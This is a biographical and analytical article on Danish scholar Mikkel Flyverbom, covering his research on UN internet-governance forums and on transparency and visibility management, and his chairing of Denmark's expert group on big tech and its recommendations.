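# Mikkel Flyverbom: career, research and public work on digital technology

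## Education, doctoral research and career at Copenhagen Business School

Mikkel Flyverbom is Professor of Communication and Digital Transformations at Copenhagen Business School (CBS). He studies how digital technologies affect organisations and societies, and how public authorities and companies try to govern those technologies. Most Danes who know his name know it from his work outside the university. He chaired the government's expert group on big tech, sits on the Data Ethics Council and has written columns on technology for the newspaper *Politiken* since 2018, according to his CBS staff profile, *Mikkel Flyverbom*. Journalists also call him often. For the first two months of 2026, the press log on CBS's research portal lists him in coverage of Danish authorities turning away from Elon Musk's platform X and of new revelations about Facebook.

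His first subject was internet governance, the making of rules, standards and institutions for the internet by states, companies, technical bodies and civil society. The internet crosses borders and private firms own much of it, so no single government can decide how to allocate domain names or who should pay to bring poorer countries online. In the early 2000s the United Nations tried to handle such questions through multi-stakeholder forums, where governments, business and civil society deliberate together. Until then, companies and campaigners had usually taken part only as observers, because the UN is an organisation of member states.

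Flyverbom later became interested in datafication, the turning of activities and relations into digital data that organisations can store, analyse and act on. For example, when passengers tap their cards, a bus company can record the time and place of each journey and use a few million of these records to plan routes. In *Disclosing and concealing*, Flyverbom (2016) connected datafication to his first subject, internet governance. He wrote that most research on internet governance had looked at new institutions and at the dealings between public and private actors, while the digital realm also "involves more subtle forms of governance and politics".

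Transparency usually means making information open so that others can inspect and judge it, as when a ministry publishes its accounts and a journalist checks them. This assumes that the published information gives a fair view of what is not published. Much of Flyverbom's later research, including his book *The Digital Prism* (2019), questions that assumption.

### Education and doctorate

Neither Flyverbom's staff profile nor the short biographies on host institutions' websites name a bachelor's or master's degree, or a university that awarded one. CITS, a research centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he is a research fellow, mentions only "a background in communication".

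He studied at The New School for Social Research, a graduate school in New York. In *Digital Superpowers and the ‘Reality Business’*, a post on a CBS blog, Flyverbom (2017) recalls a lecture there by "one of my professors", who opened with thoughts on social taboos, guilt and shame. The post gives no dates or degree, so he may have spent a semester abroad there or taken a full master's programme.

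An older Copenhagen Business School profile lists Flyverbom's doctoral thesis as number 2006-12 in the school's PhD series, a 386-page volume published by Samfundslitteratur in Frederiksberg. The thesis title is unconfirmed.

Flyverbom's publications from before and after his doctoral research suggest its subject. Stockholm University's *About the project* lists a 2006 chapter with Hans Krause Hansen, later a regular co-author, on global networks "in the service of development", and two 2008 chapters with S. Bislev on business and multi-stakeholder participation in internet regulation. An article in the journal *Global Networks* followed in 2010, and a book, *The Power of Networks*, in 2011. Both deal with two UN bodies that had been replaced by the end of 2006. If Flyverbom watched those bodies at work, as an ethnographer would, he must have done at least part of the fieldwork as a doctoral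 student.

### Two forums at the United Nations

The UN Information and Communication Technologies (ICT) Task Force worked on the digital divide, the gap between rich and poor countries in access to those technologies. The UN wanted it to bring public and private development projects together and to run a trust fund for them. The UN set up the Working Group on Internet Governance to restart talks that had deadlocked at the World Summit on the Information Society. Before the deadlock, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, had tried and failed to take control of internet governance. Bai (2013) recounts both histories in a review of *The Power of Networks*.

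Flyverbom studied the two through what he calls a multi-sited ethnography. An ethnographer spends time with a group, observes what its members do and asks them about it. In a multi-sited ethnography, the researcher follows one subject through several settings instead of staying in one. This method suits an issue that was discussed in consultations, summits and committee meetings.

He took his concepts from governmentality studies and actor-network theory. Governmentality studies, which go back to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, focus more on the everyday techniques of governing, such as lists, consultations and reports, than on laws and rulers. Actor-network theory traces how people, documents and devices become linked firmly enough to act as one. This linking is called "translation", and it happens when one party defines a problem so that others see a role for themselves in the solution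 and take it.

In the abstract of the 2010 article, reprinted in Copenhagen Business School's *New publication* (2010), Flyverbom objects that researchers on networks and governance tend to treat an organisation and its issue as separate and fixed. He calls his approach practice-oriented, relational and agnostic, meaning that he looks at what people in a forum do, assumes that the forum and its issue take shape together, and does not decide in advance who the participants are. Bai singles out the agnosticism as distinctive. Other scholars begin with three sectors and ask how they got along, whereas Flyverbom asks how a group came to count as a stakeholder.

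He is also wary of calling what went on in these forums "governance", because the word suggests state power and concrete results. He prefers "ordering", which he defines as "attempts at managing and controlling things", so the term also covers attempts that fail.

The central claim is that such a forum shapes the issue it exists to govern. The Task Force is the clearer case, because the issue it dealt with changed from a shortage of aid money to, largely, a question of policy and markets. It began by holding consultations around the world to find contributors to the trust fund. Existing UN agencies saw it as a competitor and showed little interest, so it looked elsewhere, and business became an important partner. The trust fund became less important, and the Task Force became a place for discussing policy, with liberalisation of the ICT sector as an aim. Participants at its three Global Forums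 discussed market-based finance, a favourable policy environment, education and partnerships.

Civil society got a third of the seats in the Working Group, largely because the different groups put forward their own candidates. According to Bai, this was the first time in the UN's history that civil society had the same rights and responsibilities as governments and business. In a series of open consultations, the Working Group's members and guests discussed internet governance as a global, social and political issue that cut across sectors. A body with that membership was unlikely to treat it as a technical matter for engineers and telecoms ministries.

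Flyverbom acknowledges that the openness had drawbacks. Both forums stressed broad representation at the start, then in most cases treated their members as individuals, who could speak more freely than delegates can. Both set out to create consensus but settled for a weak version of it, and even that often meant avoiding contentious subjects and postponing decisions. He defends the forums on the grounds that they allowed very different groups to work together "without being asked to agree", which nobody had managed before on this scale at the UN. A critic could fairly reply that people can collaborate on those terms for a long time without governing anything.

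### How far the evidence goes

The order of events in the Task Force is good evidence for the central claim, because the agenda changed after the agencies held back and businesses joined. But Bai also attributes the change to a growing awareness that direct aid was not the most effective remedy. On that explanation, people changed their minds about development policy and might have done so whoever else took part. An ethnographer can document both influences and show how they combined. Two cases are not enough to determine how much each mattered, because there is no similar task force without businesses to compare with this one.

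The book looks beyond the life of the two bodies, following the issue in and around the UN over almost a decade. Flyverbom divides this period into five "moments": turning the digital revolution into a problem, engaging stakeholders, organising the forums, shaping the issues and, finally, displacement. In 2006 the UN Global Alliance for ICT and Development replaced the Task Force, and the Internet Governance Forum replaced the Working Group. Flyverbom does not consider this a failure. The Global Alliance brought in civil society, which had been under-represented in the Task Force, and the Internet Governance Forum put few restrictions on who could take part or what they could raise.

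Bai goes further and writes that this constant change "gradually perfects the multi-stakeholder arrangement", pointing to subjects that the forums had once avoided and on which members of the new forum slowly reached consensus. The book seems weak support for so strong a claim. By Bai's own account, Flyverbom says he does not aim to examine how effective the forums were, and he leaves aside the considerable debate over whether the UN should be involved at all. Bai's more careful verdict, that the study is "more a thorough introduction than an evaluation", seems right.

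Otherwise the review is warm, with particular praise for the first-hand observations from insiders. Gershman (2013), of New York University, also reviewed the book for *Public Administration Review*. The endorsements may well be sincere, but they deserve less weight because they came from people close to Flyverbom's own line of work. Ronald Deibert of the University of Toronto called the book "a timely and important contribution" in a blurb that Copenhagen Business School reprinted in *New book by Mikkel Flyverbom* (2011), and J.P. Singh, then at Georgetown University, supplied another. Singh later published with Flyverbom on participation in development projects, and Deibert did so on the governance of digital technology and the role of business in it.

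A study of this design is good at finding mechanisms that no one could learn from an official report. It can show, for instance, that a nomination procedure can decide what an issue is about, or that people seated as individuals speak more freely but have a weaker mandate. Researchers can then look for these mechanisms in other forums. The design is poor at showing effects, and it cannot establish whether a single rule of the internet, or a single connection in a poor country, would have been different without the two bodies. A researcher who starts without assumptions about who matters may also give too little weight to power that the parties held beforehand. The United States government, for example, had a contract with ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages the domain name system, until 2016, regardless of who had seats in the Working Group.

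### Posts in Copenhagen and abroad

Flyverbom has made his career at Copenhagen Business School, which published his thesis. By August 2010 he was associate professor in what was then the Department of Intercultural Communication and Management. He also directed the bachelor's and master's programmes in Business Administration and Organizational Communication, according to his Internet Policy Review author page, *Mikkel Flyverbom*. He still gave the old department as his address in a September 2016 article.

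Flyverbom gave his inaugural lecture, on "seeing, knowing and governing in a datafied world", on 19 January 2018. Copenhagen Business School's *Digital Transformations* (2018) announced him as "Professor (MSO)" in the Department of Management, Society and Communication. MSO stands for *med særlige opgaver* ("with special responsibilities"), a grade of professor that Danish universities normally grant for a fixed number of years. A year later, the school's *Mikkel Flyverbom becomes a member of Djøf’s 'TechDK Kommission'* (2019) called him simply "Professor". This was probably not a promotion, since the school's *MSC Professor heads government expert group* (2022) used the suffix again in July 2022.

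His current profile gives his title as "Professor", with no suffix. The school used that title loosely in 2019, so this alone does not prove that his grade changed. If he did become an ordinary full professor, he most likely did so after July 2022, but the year is not established.

Flyverbom was founding academic director of the BSc in Business Administration and Digital Management, which the school still described as new in January 2019, and he remains its study director. In the same period he was academic co-director of a CBS research platform called "Transformations: Technology, Data and Knowledge in the Digital Age". The Santa Barbara centre calls him the platform's sole director, but the school's own description is the better authority. The older CBS profile lists him as co-director of the Digital Transformations Platform.

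He has been a visiting professor at Stanford University, the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Rutgers University, according to HIIG's *Mikkel Flyverbom, Prof. Dr*, which gives no dates. His publication list includes a paper for a Friday seminar in the autumn quarter of 2011 at SCANCOR, which has brought Nordic scholars to Stanford since 1989. The seminar could have been part of a stay of several months or a visit of a single afternoon, so the paper doesn't establish when he was a visiting professor there.

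Flyverbom's German connections are better documented. He sits on the scientific advisory council of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Mikkel Flyverbom* also lists him as a research fellow there, also in Berlin, for only five days, from 4 to 8 December 2023, in a group on the digital economy and internet policy.

Two grants marked Flyverbom's shift from studying the United Nations to studying data and visibility. One supported a five-year Swedish project, led by Christina Garsten, in which he studied how internet companies, think tanks and international organisations turn digital traces into predictions they can act on. The other was a Google Research Award. In an older CBS profile, which the course directory Coursalytics reproduces in *Mikkel Flyverbom*, he states that the award funded his work on digital technologies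 and the management of visibility. The award is relevant to his later work advising a government on how to rein in companies like Google.

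## Research on transparency and visibility

Campaigners and regulators who ask for transparency usually argue that if an organisation publishes information about itself, outsiders can see what it is doing, so it has to answer for its conduct and behaves better. In 1913 the American lawyer Louis Brandeis gave this argument its best-known image when he wrote of sunlight as the best of disinfectants. Digital technology seems to strengthen the case, because a ministry that once printed a summary of its spending can now put every invoice online at almost no cost.

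In *Transparency*, Flyverbom (2016) argues that publishing information does not by itself show what an organisation is really like. His examples include police body cameras.

Police body-camera footage is shaped by choices made before anyone watches it. A police force decides which officers wear a camera and when they switch it on, and the film leaves out whatever happened in the half-minute before. The lens also takes in only part of a street. Flyverbom thinks people easily forget the device, and he compares them to a pilot who cannot tell the signals on the control panel from the actual state of the engine. Viewers must then interpret the film, and an officer and a civil rights lawyer may find different events in the same clip. People with strong convictions may use it to confirm what they already believe about the moments off camera.

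The direction in which information flows also matters for power. Superiors may watch subordinates or the reverse, and an organisation may observe its surroundings or let outsiders look in. Police body cameras are meant to expose the police, but they mostly film other people, so they also give the police a record of the public.

Flyverbom uses the term "visibility management" for the work of deciding what to show, what to hide and to whom. He argues that every transparency effort involves it. On this view, a company that publishes its salaries and one that guards a prototype are both managing visibility. In both cases, the questions are who decides, what tools they use, and what becomes hidden as a result.

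### The joint papers

Flyverbom developed the idea largely with co-authors. His earliest paper with Hans Krause Hansen, a colleague at Copenhagen Business School, was a 2006 chapter on development. *Technological imageries and governance arrangements* was still on his first subject. By 2011 Flyverbom had presented papers at the first Global Conference on Transparency Research, according to Copenhagen Business School.

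*The politics of transparency and the calibration of knowledge* (2015) shifted attention from information to the instruments that produce it, which Hansen and Flyverbom call "disclosure devices". They compare three. Due diligence, the background check a firm runs on a prospective partner, produces qualitative knowledge, rankings produce numbers, and big data analysis produces patterns found by algorithms. When a company is choosing a foreign supplier, for example, an investigator may report that the owner has questionable associates, a corruption index may place the country in the top twenty, and software may flag odd payments. Each device makes the supplier "transparent", but the company could reasonably reach a different decision from each. The paper treats these devices as forces that build and break business relationships, whereas earlier work had mostly examined whether the information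 was complete and timely.

In *Sunlight in Cyberspace?*, a sole-authored article from the same year, Flyverbom (2015) argued more generally that transparency efforts manage visibilities more than they provide insight. The article appeared in a special issue of the *European Journal of Social Theory* that he introduced with Hansen and Lars Thøger Christensen, another Copenhagen colleague.

The three also wrote "The transparency-power nexus" for *Management Communication Quarterly*. (Stockholm University's publication list gives the title as "The power-transparency nexus".) Its subtitle names two kinds of control, observational and regularizing. Observational control involves watching people, as a manager watches staff or a guard watches prisoners. Regularizing control works at a distance. When an industry adopts a shared standard for disclosure, each firm starts to keep its records, and perhaps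 run its business, in the form the standard requires, even if nobody reads the reports. "The transparency-power nexus" argues that transparency is a way of exercising power, including over the people who disclose, as well as the check on power that campaigners usually present it as.

Flyverbom's fullest definition of visibility management appears in *The Management of Visibilities in the Digital Age* (2016), which he wrote with Paul Leonardi, Cynthia Stohl and Michael Stohl of the University of California, Santa Barbara. They define it as the many ways in which organisations try to "curate and control their presence, relations, and comprehension" towards their surroundings. They use "management" to mean steering in a broad sense, which need not involve a manager. The definition covers secrecy, surveillance and disclosure, and they treat secrecy as neither good nor bad in itself.

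Flyverbom and colleagues also make the stronger claim that visibility is the "root affordance", which makes three others possible. An affordance is something a technology lets people do, provided they notice they can do it. Leonardi and Jeffrey Treem had earlier identified all four in workplace technology. On an office messaging system, third parties can read an exchange between two colleagues (visibility), the exchange stays on record (persistence), the writers can polish a message before sending it (editability), and onlookers can infer who works with whom (association).

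That seems doubtful for editability, which depends on a period when nobody else can see the draft. The phrase has still caught on. *Digital Technology and Voice*, a case study of how online platforms shaped public discussion of everyday racism, builds on it and reports that some users brought experiences of racism into view, while others obscured them by manipulating content and spreading confusion.

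*Managing Opacity* (Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi, 2016), written for the same journal section, distinguishes visibility from transparency. Something is visible if people can see it, and transparent if they can easily see through it. A company that gives an investigator a million unsorted emails makes them all visible, but the investigator may learn nothing from them. The distinction is useful for reading Flyverbom, who often uses "transparency" for both the effort to be open and the clarity that is supposed to follow.

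*Datastructuring* (Flyverbom and John Murray, 2018) examines the sorting that takes place before anyone discloses anything. Raw digital traces are of little use until people and software have labelled and arranged them so that an algorithm can recognise them. Flyverbom and Murray call this work datastructuring. They argue that it is circular, because social choices shape the categories, the categories become part of the technology, and the technology then shapes what people do. Facebook's treatment of Nick Ut's photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing napalm, which Flyverbom discusses in *The Digital Prism* (2019), fits this pattern. The platform had a category for nudity but none that would let its software recognise a historic war photograph, so it took the picture down, including when a Norwegian newspaper posted it.

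### Google's transparency reports

In *Disclosing and concealing*, Flyverbom applies the theory to the transparency reports that Google and other internet and telecoms companies publish. These reports give the number of requests each government makes for user data or content removal, and record cases where a state filters or shuts off the internet.

The reports do not describe the agreements or working relationships between companies and states, or the other ways in which the companies control and share data. Some states are missing because they refuse to share the information. The reports also rarely explain how the figures were compiled. The most serious omission was the user data that Google supplied to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Flyverbom writes that Google made clear that its reports had excluded this data only after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013.

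Flyverbom stresses that companies publish transparency reports voluntarily and so choose the content and format. But he also quotes Google's blog, which said that, in the US government's view, the law did not allow the company to publish requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The state therefore imposed the largest gap, but Google can fairly be blamed for publishing totals for years without a prominent warning that a whole class of requests was missing. Flyverbom makes roughly this complaint in the *Transparency* article, where he says it is no surprise that such a report contains secrets but objects to the silence about its limits.

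Flyverbom concludes that the reports direct public attention toward intrusive governments and away from the companies. They also promote policymaking based on numbers, which the companies themselves supply. The companies regard politicians as too emotional about the internet, and a table of requests by country suggests that sensible people should argue from figures instead.

The omissions are well documented, but the effect on attention is an inference. Testing it would require comparing press coverage or parliamentary questions before and after the reports began, or in countries with and without them. Later events give the inference little support. By 2019 Flyverbom himself wrote that the key questions were increasingly about the roles and responsibilities of the tech giants. If the reports served to keep the companies out of view, they did not do so for long, although the shift might have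 come sooner without them. Snowden's leaks also give some support to the common belief in transparency, because the public learned from them what the reports had left out.

*Disclosing and concealing* extends the argument with two shorter cases. In the first, Facebook presented itself as a neutral utility until people learned that human curators helped to choose its "Trending" news stories. Flyverbom points out that states have long regulated news companies strictly, so keeping the curators out of sight had legal as well as commercial value. The second case is the "data double", the sum of a person's digital traces, which an authority may come to treat as the person. He borrows an example from the critic Evgeny Morozov, in which governments that once understood terrorism through history and foreign policy begin to see it as a shortage of signals and respond by collecting more data.

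### *The Digital Prism*

The 2019 book brings these strands together and calls the common view the "transparency formula". According to the formula, more information means more clarity, and clarity leads to accountability. People who praise open organisations speak of windows, or of "naked organizations", a phrase that Flyverbom (2019), in *Organizations Gone Transparent*, takes from the business literature. The book's title uses the image of a prism instead. A prism lets light through but bends it and splits it into colours, so what comes out depends on the prism as well as on the light. Flyverbom argues that digital technologies similarly alter how people and organisations appear to those who view them through these technologies.

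The prism metaphor suits the part of the theory about technology better than the part about what companies choose to publish. A prism bends light in a fixed way, so anyone who knows the angles can work back to the source. Researchers can sometimes correct for a technology's distortions in the same way, for instance when they know which groups a set of phone data under-represents. They cannot correct for a company's choices like this, because the company can choose differently next year.

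Flyverbom opens the book with three companies that advertise their openness. One is Google, which promotes transparency in its work culture and in politics. But he reports that visitors to its headquarters must first sign an agreement not to reveal anything they learn, or even that the agreement exists. Google also does not disclose its earnings for specific countries, and its staff will not discuss how it makes money from user data across its services.

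When the US Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy at the centre of a scandal over Facebook users' data, he said repeatedly that users had "complete control". Facebook's privacy settings let users decide who sees a post, but they do not stop the company from collecting data on users' friends and on people who have never joined, or from buying more from data brokers. Flyverbom had already described such settings in the *Transparency* article as a way of choosing an audience, and he thought the companies' real achievement was getting people to accept them as privacy protection.

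Buffer, a small social media company, went much further than either. It showed employees one another's salaries and gave them wristbands that tracked their sleep, which a founder credited with an "amazing effect on productivity". All staff could read all emails, and they could take unlimited holiday if they told everyone. Flyverbom reports that people drifted from the shared email to other channels and that hardly anyone took a holiday, especially because they could see that their bosses never did. This case supports the argument best because it concerns what people did when others could watch them. However, it lacks a comparison, and staff at a firm with unlimited holiday but no shared announcements might also take little time off.

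The book draws on several years of contact with the industry. The Google Research Award paid for a semester at Stanford University and gave Flyverbom "very useful contacts inside Google", as he writes in the acknowledgements. He thanks Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet and a Google vice-president, for his support. He talked with policy directors, policy managers and senior staff at Google and Facebook in California, and with employees of both companies in Europe. He also used company blogs and followed the firms through hearings and public events. Later, a Fulbright grant and a fellowship at Rutgers University gave him time to write.

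This is good access, and the money does not seem to have softened his account of Google. But the people he had access to were employed to present the company, and they were managing what a visiting professor could see. A visitor who has signed a non-disclosure agreement cannot easily quote what he heard, which may explain why so many of the examples come from public material.

The book moves from individuals to organisations and then to societies. At the level of individuals, Flyverbom discusses "cybervetting", in which employers look up job applicants online and applicants tidy their profiles in response. At the level of societies, he examines decisions that authorities and companies leave partly to algorithms, and the limits of transparency as a remedy. For example, a bank could publish its whole formula for scoring loan applicants, and a rejected applicant would still not know whether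 the data were accurate or whether a human would have decided otherwise.

### Later articles in *Organization Theory*

Two later articles in *Organization Theory* extend the theory. One, a joint article from 2021, applies it to the future. Organisations cannot observe what has not happened, so they assemble stories, statistics and digital traces into a picture of what is coming, and then act on it. The article sorts these pictures into four templates, from "indicative snapshots" to "phantasmagoric fictions". A forecast can also change what it describes. If police software predicts burglaries in a district and the force sends more patrols there, the officers may record more crime or may deter it. Either way, no one can find out what would have happened without the forecast.

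In *Overlit* (2022), Flyverbom shifts his focus from how organisations disclose information to how technology exposes people. He argues that "digital architectures" of data and algorithms make people visible in and around organisations in new ways, so that managing visibility becomes a concern for everyone. The title suggests that there can be too much light, in reply to Brandeis's remark that sunlight is the best disinfectant.

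The essay formed part of an exchange with Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", and Michael Power, known for the idea of an "audit society" in which organisations reshape themselves so that auditors can check them. In *Theorizing the economy of traces*, Power writes that he must revise his own theory in light of Zuboff's warnings and Flyverbom's image of an overlit society. His theory now centres on the traces that people leave and the ability to follow them. Power's response shows that the image is useful to other theorists, but it doesn't establish that the image is accurate.

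### The case for disclosure rules

A company that doesn't want to publish anything could use the theory to argue against a new reporting duty. It could tell a regulator that every disclosure hides something and influences its readers, so the new reports would also give only a partial picture.

Flyverbom wants to study the side effects of disclosure in order to improve it. He writes in the *Transparency* article that his point is not "to call for less transparency", and he accepts that disclosure may do real good against corruption and misconduct. But in *Disclosing and concealing*, he says that he is not simply asking for fuller reports, because a fuller report would guide attention too.

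The reply clarifies what he intends, but the theory still has no measure for telling a better disclosure from a worse one. A company might design its own report, or it might follow a format set by law and have an outside auditor check the figures. Both reports are managed visibilities, but almost any outsider would prefer the audited one. Flyverbom's criticisms of Google suggest the same preference. He objects that the company started the reports itself, chose the format and did not explain how it compiled the numbers. A disclosure law could readily address each complaint, so the theory is more useful to someone drafting such a law than to someone opposing it.

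How well the theory supports an argument in such a debate depends on which of its claims is used. One clear case is enough to show that information does not always bring insight, and Flyverbom gives several. The claim that all transparency is visibility management cannot be refuted by observation, because any disclosure leaves something out. It works as a definition and is valuable for the questions it prompts.

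Flyverbom makes some claims that researchers could test, but he mostly leaves them as suggestions. He notes, for example, that Zuckerberg's online question sessions drew close to 70,000 questions and comments for a single hour, which let the company choose what to answer. A researcher could compare the questions Zuckerberg answered with those he passed over to find out whether he avoided the hard ones. Flyverbom also suggests that companies leak information strategically, and mentions the iPhone 4 prototype that turned up in a bar in 2010, but he gives no evidence that Apple planned it. The broad definition of visibility management that he wrote with Leonardi and the Stohls allows for visibility that nobody intended. But the word "management" suggests intent, and most of his examples feature a company with something to gain, so a reader can easily see strategy where there was only habit or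 accident.

The companies Flyverbom studied are also unusual because he chose organisations with an explicit commitment to transparency. That choice suits a study of how the ideal works in practice, but it offers little evidence about firms, such as slaughterhouses or local banks, that publish what the law requires without promoting openness. The old formula may hold up better for them than it does in Silicon Valley. Flyverbom has not used the theory to argue for asking less of companies, and the expert group on big tech that he later chaired called for researchers to have access to AI models.

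## Service on Danish advisory bodies

Flyverbom's earliest known advisory post dates from January 2019, when Djøf, a Danish trade union for economists, lawyers and business graduates, appointed him to its new TechDK commission. Djøf wanted the commission to discuss how technology was changing Danish society and suggest ways to regulate it. According to Copenhagen Business School, the chair, business leader Stine Bosse, told *Politiken* that she expected it to recommend controls on how the tech giants use personal data. As a union body, the commission had no official standing and could only publish its views and hope politicians adopted them. It was still active in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, when four of its members answered questions from Djøf (2022) about the responsibilities of tech giants in a war.

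Later in 2019 Flyverbom joined the Data Ethics Council, which helps companies and the public sector use data responsibly and advises the government, parliament and public authorities, according to CBS's *Mikkel Flyverbom appointed member of Dataetisk råd (Data Ethics Council)*. Much of data ethics concerns choices that the law leaves open. For example, a hospital may be legally allowed to reuse old patient records to train a diagnostic program but still want to know whether it should. Ministries may disregard the council's opinions. These opinions are collective, so they are poor evidence of what Flyverbom or any other individual member thinks.

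He was then part of the government's Digital Partnership, which advised on how Denmark could use new technology, and later joined the Digitisation Council. He was the only researcher among the council's 11 members, according to CBS's *Digitalisation*. The other ten were top executives from public and private companies, trade unions and industry associations. The council's task was to follow up on a national strategy from May 2022 with 61 initiatives, which the government hoped would ease labour shortages, help the green transition and make companies more competitive. When he was appointed, Flyverbom said that digitalisation had for too long "focused blindly on technological opportunities rather than human needs". He had little room to change that on the council, because the government had already written the strategy and most of his colleagues ran large organisations with an interest in carrying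 it out.

In March 2023 Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 22. februar 2023* (2023) confirmed that the new coalition government would keep the Digitisation Council and had moved it from the Ministry of Finance to the new digital ministry. Flyverbom's staff profile still lists the Data Ethics Council, but his membership of the Digitisation Council and of the expert group for the Digital Taskforce for AI is unconfirmed as of late 2026. The taskforce has set itself a target of freeing the equivalent of 30,000 full-time public employees by 2035.

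### The expert group on big tech

Flyverbom became a public figure in June 2022, when the government made him chair of its expert group on big tech. The group grew out of a government initiative from August 2021 on fairer competition and consumer protection. CBS (2022) described its job as developing concrete suggestions on matters such as algorithms, data harvesting and the use of consent to protect people's data. The group had no powers. The business minister personally picked each member, civil servants from the ministry served as the secretariat, and any minister could send the group a question. The mandate also required the group to involve the Data Ethics Council, on which Flyverbom also sat, in its work.

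Twelve members were expected under the mandate, but the first report lists 11. They included two computer scientists, a political scientist, the head of a regional television station, a human rights researcher and several people who campaign or lecture on digital life. None is listed as an employee of a big tech company.

In June 2023, the month of the group's first report, two of its members also published DataEthics.eu's *Big Techs Soft Power Danmark* (2023), a critical study of Danish organisations that had accepted money or other support from big tech. They disclosed their seats on the group in the foreword, but a tech company could still reasonably ask whether the group would listen to it. Flyverbom addressed this kind of doubt in slides for parliament's digital committee, where he wrote that the group was neither for nor against digitalisation and looked at what drives it and the conditions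 under which it happens. The group also avoided a fixed definition of big tech, largely so that it would not single out named companies.

DataEthics.eu's *Recommendations on How to Meet Soft Power* proposes that experts on official bodies always declare their political and financial interests. That rule would cover Flyverbom's Google Research Award, which he had already made public. It would be hard to argue from the advisory group's recommendations that the money made him lenient.

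### The first report: business models

The group published its first report in June 2023 and an English edition, *Democratic Control over Big Tech Business Models* (2023), the following month. The report starts with how big tech companies make money. They offer services that appear free, record what users do, use those records to predict what users will do next, and let advertisers target them on that basis. The longer people stay, the more data and attention a company has to sell, so it has a reason to design services that are hard to leave. In his foreword, Flyverbom compared the tech industry with others, where the state requires oversight, risk assessments and product declarations, and sets age limits for some goods.

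Three of the 13 recommendations concern the collection of data. The group wanted to raise from 13 to 16 the age at which children can consent to the processing of their data without a parent. EU data protection law (the GDPR) lets each country set this limit anywhere between those ages. The group also wanted users to be able to refuse tracking and still use a service. Finally, it proposed that the European Commission take over enforcement of the GDPR against big tech companies. Most of these companies have their European base in Ireland, so a Danish authority often has to ask the Irish one to act, even when the users harmed are Danes. The Commission already had that role under two newer EU laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) on online platforms and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) on dominant ones.

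"Retention mechanisms" are features that keep people on a service, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks that reward daily use. The group wanted companies to leave these features off by default and ask users about each one separately, so that users could not turn them all on with one careless click. It also proposed a "neutrality button" that would clear a user's algorithmic preferences and show posts in chronological order.

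The report is inconsistent about how to limit screen time. Its summary lists a "time limit for use of social media by children", but in the detailed text the group asks only for a notification after, say, two hours, and says an enforced break could be considered. A notification seems mild given that, according to figures the group cited, Danes aged 16 and 17 were spending almost five and a half hours a day on social media.

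On prediction, the group asked for a ban on targeting advertising at users of any age through profiling. The DSA already banned this for minors. The wording is again inconsistent, because the same paragraph begins by calling for a blanket ban on automatic processing of personal data, which, taken literally, would stop a music service from suggesting songs. The group also proposed that companies assess the impact of their algorithms before launching them, and that the EU reconsider whether platforms should be exempt from liability for illegal content that their own algorithms have promoted.

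It also recommended that researchers get more data than the DSA gives them, including data on matters that the companies do not regard as systemic risks. This recommendation is the closest to Flyverbom's research on visibility management, because it would give the companies less control over what outsiders see.

The last three recommendations were meant to protect children from unsuitable content. The first was effective age verification, for example through the EU's planned digital identity wallet when someone downloads an app. The second was to make reporting a post as easy as liking it. The third was a design code modelled partly on the British one, which has 15 standards and applies to any service that children are likely to use, whether or not it is aimed at them.

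The group acknowledged that the evidence behind some of this was thin, writing that research on social media and well-being gave no clear picture and that research on political polarisation was inconclusive. For retention mechanisms, it invoked a precautionary principle, under which the state protects users from them as far as possible until more is known. This is easy to accept, since anyone who misses autoplay can turn it back on. The group did not invoke the principle for its proposed ban on targeted advertising, which users could not reverse and which would also affect small firms that find their customers this way.

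The group also answered the objection that children would get round age checks with a VPN (software that hides a user's location) or a parent's help. It pointed out that minors also get hold of alcohol and tobacco, but that the law still sends a signal. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because an online service, unlike a shop assistant looking at an identity card, may keep a record. Yoti, one of the tools the group mentioned, estimates age by analysing the user's face, and Meta was already introducing it. Since the group wanted companies to collect less data, it might have said more about what adults would have to hand over to prove their age.

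### How the government used the first report

The government responded immediately on 12 June 2023, when the business minister, Morten Bødskov, presented a set of initiatives and said that the tech giants "must take greater responsibility". The Star's *Denmark looks to curb collection of data on children by Big Tech* (2023) reported that the government would raise the age of data consent to 15 or 16.

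In August parliament's digital committee asked for a table showing what had become of each recommendation. The minister's reply, Erhvervsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål 114 alm. del* (2023), marks all 13 as "pursued". That word covered very different levels of commitment:

- The government promised Danish bills on two of them, the age of consent and age verification.
- It would seek support from like-minded countries for five, including the advertising ban and the right to refuse tracking, and would promote them around Denmark's EU presidency in 2025.
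- It sent the three on retention mechanisms to a European Commission review of consumer law.
- It placed the remaining three within EU work that was already under way.

The government changed some of the recommendations. The group had asked the EU to reconsider the platforms' exemption from liability. The government instead offered to contribute to guidelines on how platforms assess risks, which would leave the exemption as it was. The group also wanted the Commission to evaluate the DSA with a view to developing it further for children, but the ministry mainly answered that Denmark would help supervise the existing law. In a fact sheet the following February, Erhvervsministeriet (2024) nevertheless wrote that the government had decided to follow all 13 recommendations.

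The clearest result is the age of data consent. Parliament raised it from 13 to 15 with effect from January 2024, though the group had recommended 16. The group very probably influenced this change. The government announced it in the same month as it received the report, and SODAS's *Danish government plans to rein in tech giants* (2023), from the University of Copenhagen centre where two of the members worked, described the whole plan as based on the group's work. The extent of that influence is harder to judge, because Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland already had a limit of 16, and raising Denmark's was an obvious first step for a minister who wanted to look tough on tech giants. The report may have mainly affected the timing.

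The link is much weaker for a more drastic measure, the minimum age of 15 for social media that parties from the left, right and centre agreed on in November 2025. The digital ministry complained that pressure from the tech giants' business models was "too massive", according to The Republic's *Denmark’s government aims to ban access to social media for children*. This resembles the group's language, but the group had said that services should be safe for children in principle, and had proposed age checks and safer design rather than keeping everyone under 15 off social media. The government had also set up a separate commission on the well-being of children and young people, whose remit included their digital lives, so the idea had other possible sources.

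### The second report: artificial intelligence

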